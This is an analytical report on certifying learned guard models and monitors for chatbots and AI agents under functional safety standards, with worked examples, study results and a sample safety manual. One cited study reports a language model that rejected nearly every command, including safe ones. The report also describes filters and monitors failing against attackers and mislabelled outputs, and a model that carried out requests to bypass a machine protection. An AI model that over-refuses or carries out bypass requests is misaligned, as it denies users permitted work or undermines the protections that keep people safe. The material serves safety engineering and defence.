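Developers retrain guard models to keep up with new kinds of harm, and each retraining can change the model's behaviour on inputs nobody meant to affect. In Karne's experiments, a guard model caught 24% of the harmful requests that the chatbot would answer. One set of extra training data raised this to 89%. Another, which included harmless examples that resembled harmful ones, reduced it to less than 4%. Developers commonly add such examples to reduce false alarms.

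The evidence from earlier tests therefore doesn't carry over to the new version. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about bug fixes in ordinary software. A bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount, and the only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the program for a long time without a failure.

Retesting a guard model is much easier than retesting an aircraft. A computer can rerun 299 labelled items in minutes, and a deployer can keep using the old version until the new one passes. Developers have to keep the test items out of the training data, or the score becomes meaningless. They also need new items from time to time, because they may gradually adjust the filter to suit the old ones.

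Even a company that never retrains its filter would have to test it again after replacing the chatbot's language model. The filter would have to judge different replies, and the new model may refuse different requests.

### People who want the filter to fail

Factory workers sometimes bypass the light curtain on a press to save time, and functional safety standards expect designers to consider such foreseeable misuse. These workers don't usually want the press to injure anyone, but some chatbot users do want harmful output and may spend days looking for a way to get it.

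IEC 61508 has almost no requirements for malevolent action. In the scope of Part 5 of the new edition, IEC (2026) says that hazard and risk analysis must cover such action when it arises from a security risk, but that the document sets no other requirements for it. It refers readers to separate security standards.

A company can follow both kinds of standard. It can limit how many attempts each user gets, close accounts that keep triggering the filter, and hire people to attack the system before launch. These measures make attacks slower and more expensive, but they don't establish a probability of failure, because an attack that nobody could find last month may be on a public forum today. The obstacle is therefore permanent for filters against weapons instructions or sexual abuse images, because determined attackers are part of their normal use.

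### A filter with one closed task

Most of these obstacles are smaller when a filter has a narrow job. Suppose the cleaning shop sells 40 products and wants a filter that stops its chatbot from telling customers to combine any two that react dangerously. A chemist can define harm by marking each of the 780 possible pairs (40 × 39/2) as dangerous or safe. The danger doesn't depend on who is asking, so the filter needs little context. The filter also has a sensible safe state, a fixed message telling the customer to use one product at a time and rinse in between. Showing this message unnecessarily does little damage, and few customers have reason to trick the filter.

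The shop would still have to show that its tests match live use. The chemist's list covers every pair of products but not every way of describing them. A reply might refer to "the blue bottle", or recommend a second product several messages after the first. A second guard model might fail on the same descriptions. A rule that matches product names would probably make different mistakes, but it would also miss "the blue bottle".

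Dangerous replies should be rare in a chatbot like this, so collecting even 29 real ones could take a small shop a long time. Staff could write examples themselves, but they might leave out the odd phrasings that the filter misses. The shop would also have to repeat the tests whenever it retrained the filter, changed the chatbot or added a product.

The task is closed only if customers use just the shop's own products. Someone who already has an ammonia-based cleaner from a supermarket can ask whether to add the shop's bleach to it, and that pair isn't among the 780. The shop could extend the list to common household chemicals, or have the chatbot decline to discuss products the shop doesn't sell. Declining would require another filter to recognise when a customer means one of those products.

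## Which parts of safety certification can be adapted to learned filters

A company that wanted a safety certificate for its filter would first need a standard that allows for trained components, and few standards do. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, notes that mature functional safety standards don't deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. Engineers have mostly responded by keeping the learned part of a system out of the safety function.

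### One line in IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 grades software techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). It makes no recommendation for or against "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above.

The entry concerns only AI that helps a running system predict or correct its own faults, and it doesn't mention a classifier that performs the safety function itself. A developer can still use a technique marked "not recommended" by justifying it in the safety plan and getting the assessor's agreement.

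Engineers often read the entry more broadly. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, takes it to mean that AI as a whole is not recommended above SIL 1, mainly because AI is complex and hard to predict. The post also quotes a more hopeful passage from Part 7, which says AI can support supervision efficiently "in diverse channels of a system". A guard model running beside a fixed rule is roughly a diverse channel, meaning a second protection built differently from the first.

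The narrow reading doesn't help the maker of a guard model much, because even if the entry doesn't apply, the rest of the standard still does, and it requires a specification that a trained model doesn't have.

The third edition leaves this largely unchanged. IEC has added a clarification on AI to the scope of Part 1, but the related requirements cover only hazard and risk analysis, and IEC otherwise refers readers to outside guidance.

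### Classes and usage levels

TR 5469 is the best-known guidance of that kind. It sorts AI in two ways. The technology class describes how well existing methods fit, as *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) explains. Developers can build and review Class I technology entirely with existing methods, Class II only partly, and Class III not at all. The usage level describes what the AI does:

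| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | A guard model that blocks replies |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but can't make the decisions | A model that warns engineers when a rule-based filter seems faulty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that decides automatically | A coding assistant that helps write a payment limit |
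| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that doesn't decide automatically | A coding assistant that helps write a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A chatbot whose unsafe replies the filter has to catch |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it can't affect it | A forecasting tool beside an independent shutdown system |

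A guard model that blocks replies by itself is at level A1, the most demanding use, and probably belongs in Class II or III. According to ISO/IEC, developers can show that a model is compatible with functional safety when a known scientific relationship connects its inputs and outputs, but no such relationship predicts which sentences will lead readers to hurt themselves.

TR 5469 also adopts the IEC's definition of harm, which is physical injury or damage to health, property or the environment. This definition covers the harm from suicide instructions or dangerous cleaning advice, which a filter might block, but mostly excludes the harm from insults or false claims about an election, however much that harm matters.

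The IEC also ranks the ways to reduce a risk. A company should first make the design inherently safe, then add protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. A guardrail is a protective device. A warning that the guardrail might miss something is information, so under this ranking it cannot replace a second layer.

In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, safety engineer Peter Ladkin (2024) argues that TR 5469 takes too narrow a view of AI. Ladkin describes this view as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that queries it. In this view, the algorithm has no safety role of its own, so engineers can often check it like ordinary software. Ladkin's counterexample is a modified F-15 on which NASA tested a neural network meant to keep the plane flyable after it lost some of its control surfaces. The learned part of that plane is in the controller, where it produces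 commands rather than predictions, and a wrong command could cause a crash.

The objection is fair for flight controls but weaker for guard models, which do consist of a file of weights and an ordinary program that runs it. Ladkin also complains that TR 5469 doesn't define "model", but the published version defines "AI model". Ladkin's distinction between "precise" and "vague" subjects is more useful for filters. A subject is precise if questions about it have definite answers, such as whether a payment exceeds $500, and vague if they don't, such as whether a reply is hateful. A model of a vague subject can still be accurate, but people have to establish its accuracy through experience and expert judgement.

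Nobody has to follow TR 5469, because it contains guidance and no requirements. But Ladkin points out that courts take such documents as evidence of what the profession considers good practice, so TR 5469 could matter to a deployer accused of negligence.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. Experts in AI and in functional safety are writing it together, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a proposal for the second of its three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's project page, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. The work is slow; according to ISO/IEC, Part 1 was registered in May 2024, and comments on a committee draft of Part 3 closed only on 11 April 2026.

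### Cars, trains and machinery

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) pointed out that the car industry's safety standard assumes developers can specify a component fully and check each refinement of the design, while a trained component learns from data that is always incomplete. The paper recommended setting separate requirements for functions that nobody can fully specify, and allowing machine learning only in individual components, not across a whole system.

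In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. According to *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025), it calls for processes to manage the risks of learned components, including unpredictable behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and for monitoring throughout a vehicle's life. ISO may be about to divide the specification into parts, since its list of proposed projects includes an ISO/PAS 8800-1 on definitions and concepts (ISO, 2026).

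Railway engineers are more cautious. In April 2026, the European committee responsible for the railway software standard EN 50716 circulated a draft amendment on AI. As reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, it adds no technical requirements. It explains that the standard's table entry on AI concerns software that runs as part of the railway system, not tools that help people write such software. The committee also lists four challenges that it isn't confident anyone can solve with existing techniques or those now under development:

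1. making the training data complete and accurate enough;
2. verifying trained software whose structure nobody can analyse;
3. confirming that the software has learned the right function;
4. dealing with adversarial attacks and with models that learn correlations but not causes.

All four apply to guard models. The draft also advises users of cloud-based tools that keep changing to record the versions of models and data, and to consider keeping local copies in case the tool disappears. This advice applies to guard models too. Customers who run Llama Guard through a host can keep a copy of the model, an option that users of Perspective API did not have.

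The European Union has gone further for machines with its Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027. Makers can assess most machinery themselves, but an independent body must assess some products, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A guard model that decides whether a robot may move could be a machine's safety component, but a chatbot's filter isn't one. Lawyers could argue about whether a model that stops learning before it goes on sale is "self-evolving".

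### Certifying a monitor instead

Engineers usually get around these problems by leaving the learned part uncertified and using a small conventional program, the monitor, to put the system into a safe state if that part crosses a limit. Many carmakers take the same approach with Linux.

Sometimes the AI and the conventional safety system hardly interact. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, an AI system predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand what is happening. The AI is at usage level D because a conventional emergency shutdown system works independently of it. In factories, the AI is often the controller itself. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a safety architecture that the German research institute developed for Hitachi so that AI-based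 controls can run industrial robots safely.

Yang and Wang describe how to build a monitor for a neural network that detects pedestrians:

1. Engineers start from the hazards and write a safety rule in plain language. Theirs was that the network must detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames.
2. They translate the rule into signal temporal logic, a notation for how measurements may change over time. A related rule reads G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F₍₀,₀.₁₎(conf > 0.8)). G means "always" and F means "at some point within 0.1 seconds".
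3. A program turns the formula into a monitor, which stores recent frames and counts how many pass.
4. The engineers try to break the rule with rain, glare and sensor faults, and adjust it if it misses real hazards or raises false alarms.
5. In use, a violation triggers a fixed response that somebody has verified separately, such as a controlled stop.

If the monitor looks at 20 frames at a time, at least 18 have to pass. In one simulated run, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian, and the network's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. Only 17 frames would pass, so the monitor would raise an alarm even though the network itself gave no sign of trouble.

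Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary and 100 difficult scenarios in a driving simulator. The network failed in 31 of the difficult ones, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures (93.5%). It raised no false alarms in the ordinary ones and used less than 0.1% of the network's computing time.

With so few failures, the monitor's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 21%, so the test doesn't show that the monitor meets even the 10% limit for SIL 1. The result also follows partly from the test's design, because Yang and Wang counted failures with the same rule the monitor checks. They tested whether the monitor noticed a problem, but not whether the car then stopped in time.

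The two misses are the most relevant to text filters. In both, the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a rule that a real pedestrian must never get the label "statue", but a monitor on the road would need a second sensor to detect that the "statue" is a pedestrian. A monitor for a guard model has the same problem when the guard model confidently labels a harmful reply as safe.

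Yang and Wang also suggest that a monitor built to ASIL B could support an AI component in an ASIL D function, the strictest level for cars. ASIL B looks too low. ISO 26262 lets designers divide an ASIL D requirement between two independent parts that each meet ASIL B, but a monitor around an uncertified model has to meet ASIL D alone, because the model can't be counted as meeting any part of the requirement.

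### Actions are easier to check than words

A monitor works best when it enforces a limit that a program can measure. Suppose an AI agent handles refunds for the cleaning shop. A short program can refuse any refund that exceeds the price paid, goes to a different card or repeats an earlier refund. The program only has to look up the order, not interpret the conversation. It can't check whether the customer's complaint is true, but it limits how much the shop can lose to a false one.

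*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* shows how much depends on that lookup. For example, the command "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is acceptable if the light curtain is clear and dangerous if somebody is standing in it.

The researchers built 15 test pairs, each matching one command with a safe and an unsafe machine state, and gave them to four language models. Without the machine's current state, none of the models could reliably tell the safe case from the unsafe one, even when they had the safety rules. With the state, the best model got 13 pairs right and the worst got none, because it rejected nearly everything. A simple program that applied the rules got all 15 right, but this was guaranteed because the correct answers came from the same rules.

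Ordinary guard models did badly on commands whose safety depended on the machine's state. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 unsafe commands. IBM's Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12, but it also flagged 26 of 49 harmless ones. Neither model received the machine's state, so these results aren't fair measures of their quality, but they do show what a deployer would get by putting a text filter in front of a machine.

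Instructions to the model cannot replace a monitor either. In the same study, a language model translated typed commands into machine actions. Telling it to refuse unsafe requests stopped 23 of the 30 out-of-range commands that had previously got through. But with that instruction, three requests to bypass a protection produced machine actions when they had produced none before.

With the rule-checker, the hard work becomes writing complete rules, making sure the sensor readings are current and genuine, and preventing the state from changing between the check and the action. Functional safety engineers have almost no experience deciding what a sentence means, but they have worked on these problems for decades.

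Other results on software agents are encouraging. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) report that the rule language AgentSpec prevented unsafe actions in more than 90% of cases with coding agents, and that another system, Agent-C, followed its rules perfectly on retail and airline tests. The researchers still argue that no single guardrail is enough, because a robot's plan can match its instructions and yet be wrong for a room that has just closed, or unsafe at the robot's current speed. They call for three separately certified layers, one each for the user's intent, the surroundings and the physical motion.

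Bensalem and colleagues propose a method that gives a lower limit on the safety of the whole system even if the layers' failures are related. If each of three layers meets its requirement with a probability of 99%, all three do so at least 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 97% of the time. If the first layer is a text filter that succeeds only 69% of the time, the whole system can't do better than 69%, however good the other two layers are. Bensalem and colleagues haven't solved how to estimate these probabilities when conditions change after launch.

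### Practices that transfer now

Five practices from functional safety don't depend on how a component works inside, so a deployer can apply them to a guard model today.

The deployer does a hazard analysis before choosing a filter. It lists who could get hurt and how, including through foreseeable misuse, and records which layer is supposed to prevent each harm. This is the most direct way to discover that a free filter is the only protection against a serious harm.

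Change control means that nobody alters the system without recording the change and repeating the relevant tests. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, recommends that change control cover data, algorithms, outside libraries and open-source code as well as the company's own software. For a guard model, it should also cover the threshold and the policy text.

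Incident reporting needs a place to send reports and a way to warn other users. Software security already has both, and through them deployers learned about the malicious release of Guardrails AI within days. Makers of guard models could use the same channels to announce newly discovered blind spots.

Independent assessment at the lowest level takes only one competent outsider, so even a small company could arrange it by swapping reviews with another.

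The fifth practice is the safety manual. The example below is for an imaginary open guard model, and all the figures are invented.

| ExampleGuard 2.1 | Safety manual |
|---|---|
| Covered version | The weights file with the published checksum. No other file, including a compressed copy. |
| Function | Labels English chatbot replies that give instructions for suicide or self-harm. |
| Not covered | Other harms, other languages, images, users' messages, and replies over 1,500 words. |
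| Required settings | Threshold 0.4, with the supplied policy text. The figures below don't apply to other settings. |
| Misses | 42 of 600 harmful replies, or 7% (95% confidence interval 5% to 9%). |
| False alarms | 60 of 3,000 harmless replies, or 2%. |
| Test data | Crisis counsellors wrote and labelled the replies in March 2026. None were in the training data. |
| Attacks | Two testers got past the filter within three hours. Do not rely on it against determined users. |
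| Known weaknesses | Slang for drugs, instructions framed as fiction, and instructions spread over several replies. |
| Deployer's duties | Add a second layer of a different kind. Test the complete product on at least 300 labelled harmful replies of its own. |
| Operation | Hold each reply until the verdict arrives. If none arrives in two seconds, show the crisis message instead. |
| Changes | Repeat the tests after changing the chatbot, the filter or the audience. |
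| Faults | Report misses to the address in the repository. The makers warn registered users within five working days. |
| Support | Ends on 31 December 2027. |
| Evidence | Assessors can get the test items and results on request. No outside body has assessed this model. |

A research lab that had the measurements could write most of the manual in an afternoon. The manual states when the published figures stop applying, which the usual advice to "test before production" does not, so a deployer who changes the threshold can't honestly keep quoting the 7% figure. The manual isn't binding by itself, but a customer could attach it to a contract with the filter's supplier.

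### Practices that need changes

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) matched several possible safeguards for learned components, including redundancy, failure-rate estimates and proven-in-use claims, to clauses in existing standards. Of its five proposals, only the safety monitor provided assurance for the whole system. The other four supported claims about the component, and some need considerable changes before they suit a filter.

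A proven-in-use claim depends on knowing about past failures. If a light curtain fails to stop a press, somebody usually notices, but a harmful reply that gets past a filter leaves no trace in the filter's log. To find such failures, the deployer would have to read a random sample of the replies that passed. A deployer that read 100 a week and found nothing harmful would need 30 weeks to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of passed replies are harmful. If 1% of all replies are harmful before filtering, the filter could still be missing up to about 10% of the harmful ones. The filter, the chatbot and the audience would also all have to stay the same for those 30 weeks, which few companies would accept.

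Integrity levels for filters would have to describe more than a failure rate. A useful grade would specify the harm, language and kind of traffic it covers, set a maximum miss rate, and report separately how long the filter withstood skilled attackers. The closest thing in TR 5469 is an overview of the relative risk of each combination of technology class and usage level. A developer can use it to judge how much care a use demands, but not whether a particular model is good enough for that use.

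A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Such arguments traditionally rest on proof that the system behaves predictably in every function. According to IET, AI leaves a gap here that developers have to fill with other arguments. The cleaning shop's case might go like this:

- *Claim.* The chatbot tells customers to combine dangerous products in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations.
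- *Argument.* A rule blocks replies that name a dangerous pair, a guard model catches other descriptions, and the fallback message is safe for everyone.
- *Evidence.* The shop has a chemist's table of all 780 pairs, tests of the two layers together, and weekly samples of real conversations.
- *Assumptions.* Customers write in English and use only the shop's products.
- *Grounds for withdrawal.* The shop adds a product, retrains the filter, or finds a dangerous reply that both layers missed.

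Conventional safety cases also need updating, but the last item matters more for a filter than for a machine because a filter's case rests on statistics about how people talk, which can change without anyone touching the system. The case should have an expiry date. Writing it also exposes weak points, such as the assumption that customers use only the shop's products.

### Practices that do not transfer so far

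Tracing each requirement through the design to the code is central to conventional certification. Developers can do this for the program that runs a guard model and for the training software, as the draft railway amendment expects, but not for the model's learned behaviour, where there is no such path to trace.

Measures of test coverage fail for a similar reason. A test suite can exercise every line of the program that runs the model while trying almost none of the sentences people might write. Some properties of neural networks can be formally proved, such as giving the same answer after a tiny change to the input, but Yang and Wang note that this is difficult for large models. Even a successful proof would show only that the filter is consistent. To prove that a filter catches all harmful text, somebody would first have to define harmful text mathematically.

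A fixed failure probability against determined attackers isn't available either, however good the testing.

### Certificates and insurance for AI products

Companies can already buy several kinds of assurance for AI, which assess different things. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard, covers how a company manages its AI work. The independent assessments under the Machinery Regulation will cover a component or a machine. Product schemes fall between these two in scope. AIUC, an American start-up launched in 2025, audits AI agents against its own standard and sells insurance for them. Since 2018, Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered insurance against AI models performing worse than promised.

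Testing companies also see a market for certifying AI. TÜV Austria's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) advertises that companies can already get independent certification through the TRUSTIFAI programme. A buyer should ask any such certifier which version of the filter it tested, for which harm, and whether it examined the filter itself or only the vendor's procedures.

*KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will* (Juergens, 2026) reports that the AI laboratory of the German TÜV testing companies has yet to work out how to recognise an AI that people can trust. TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten* calls for independent tests of the most advanced models and a binding international framework. The association's members would earn money from such tests, though the proposal could still be right.

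An insurer loses money if it misjudges a filter, so it could demand a safety manual and test results before setting a price, as it might ask a factory about its sprinklers. But it loses money only on claims it has to pay, so a bad filter may be cheap to insure if the people harmed by its mistakes rarely sue or can't prove what caused the harm.

### False confidence and the cost of a certificate

Certificates could make matters worse by reassuring people too much. A certificate based on Meta's first test of Llama Guard 3 would have stated a miss rate of 7%, a fifth of the rate implied by Meta's later figures. A deployer who trusted it might have decided against adding a second layer. Printing the miss rate and test conditions on the certificate would help, but many buyers will check only whether the filter is certified.

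Certification also favours large vendors because much of its cost doesn't depend on sales. Suppose assessing one version of a guard model costs $200,000. A vendor with 1,000 customers can recover this by charging each of them $200, while a vendor with ten has to charge $20,000. A university lab that gives its model away can't recover anything. If the model needs retraining every three months, each of them has to pay for four assessments a year. Buyers could end up choosing a certified closed filter over a free one that catches more.

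This is a strong argument against requiring a certificate for every guard model, but a weaker one against assessing the products that rely on them. The lab could publish a safety manual at little cost, and the company that earns money from the product would pay for an assessment of the complete system, as Red Hat did for its version of Linux. For the shop's cleaning adviser, it might be enough for a competent outsider to spend a few days reviewing the chat logs. A counselling app for teenagers should have to meet a much higher standard. Makers who can't afford that assessment probably can't afford the second layer or the trained staff either.
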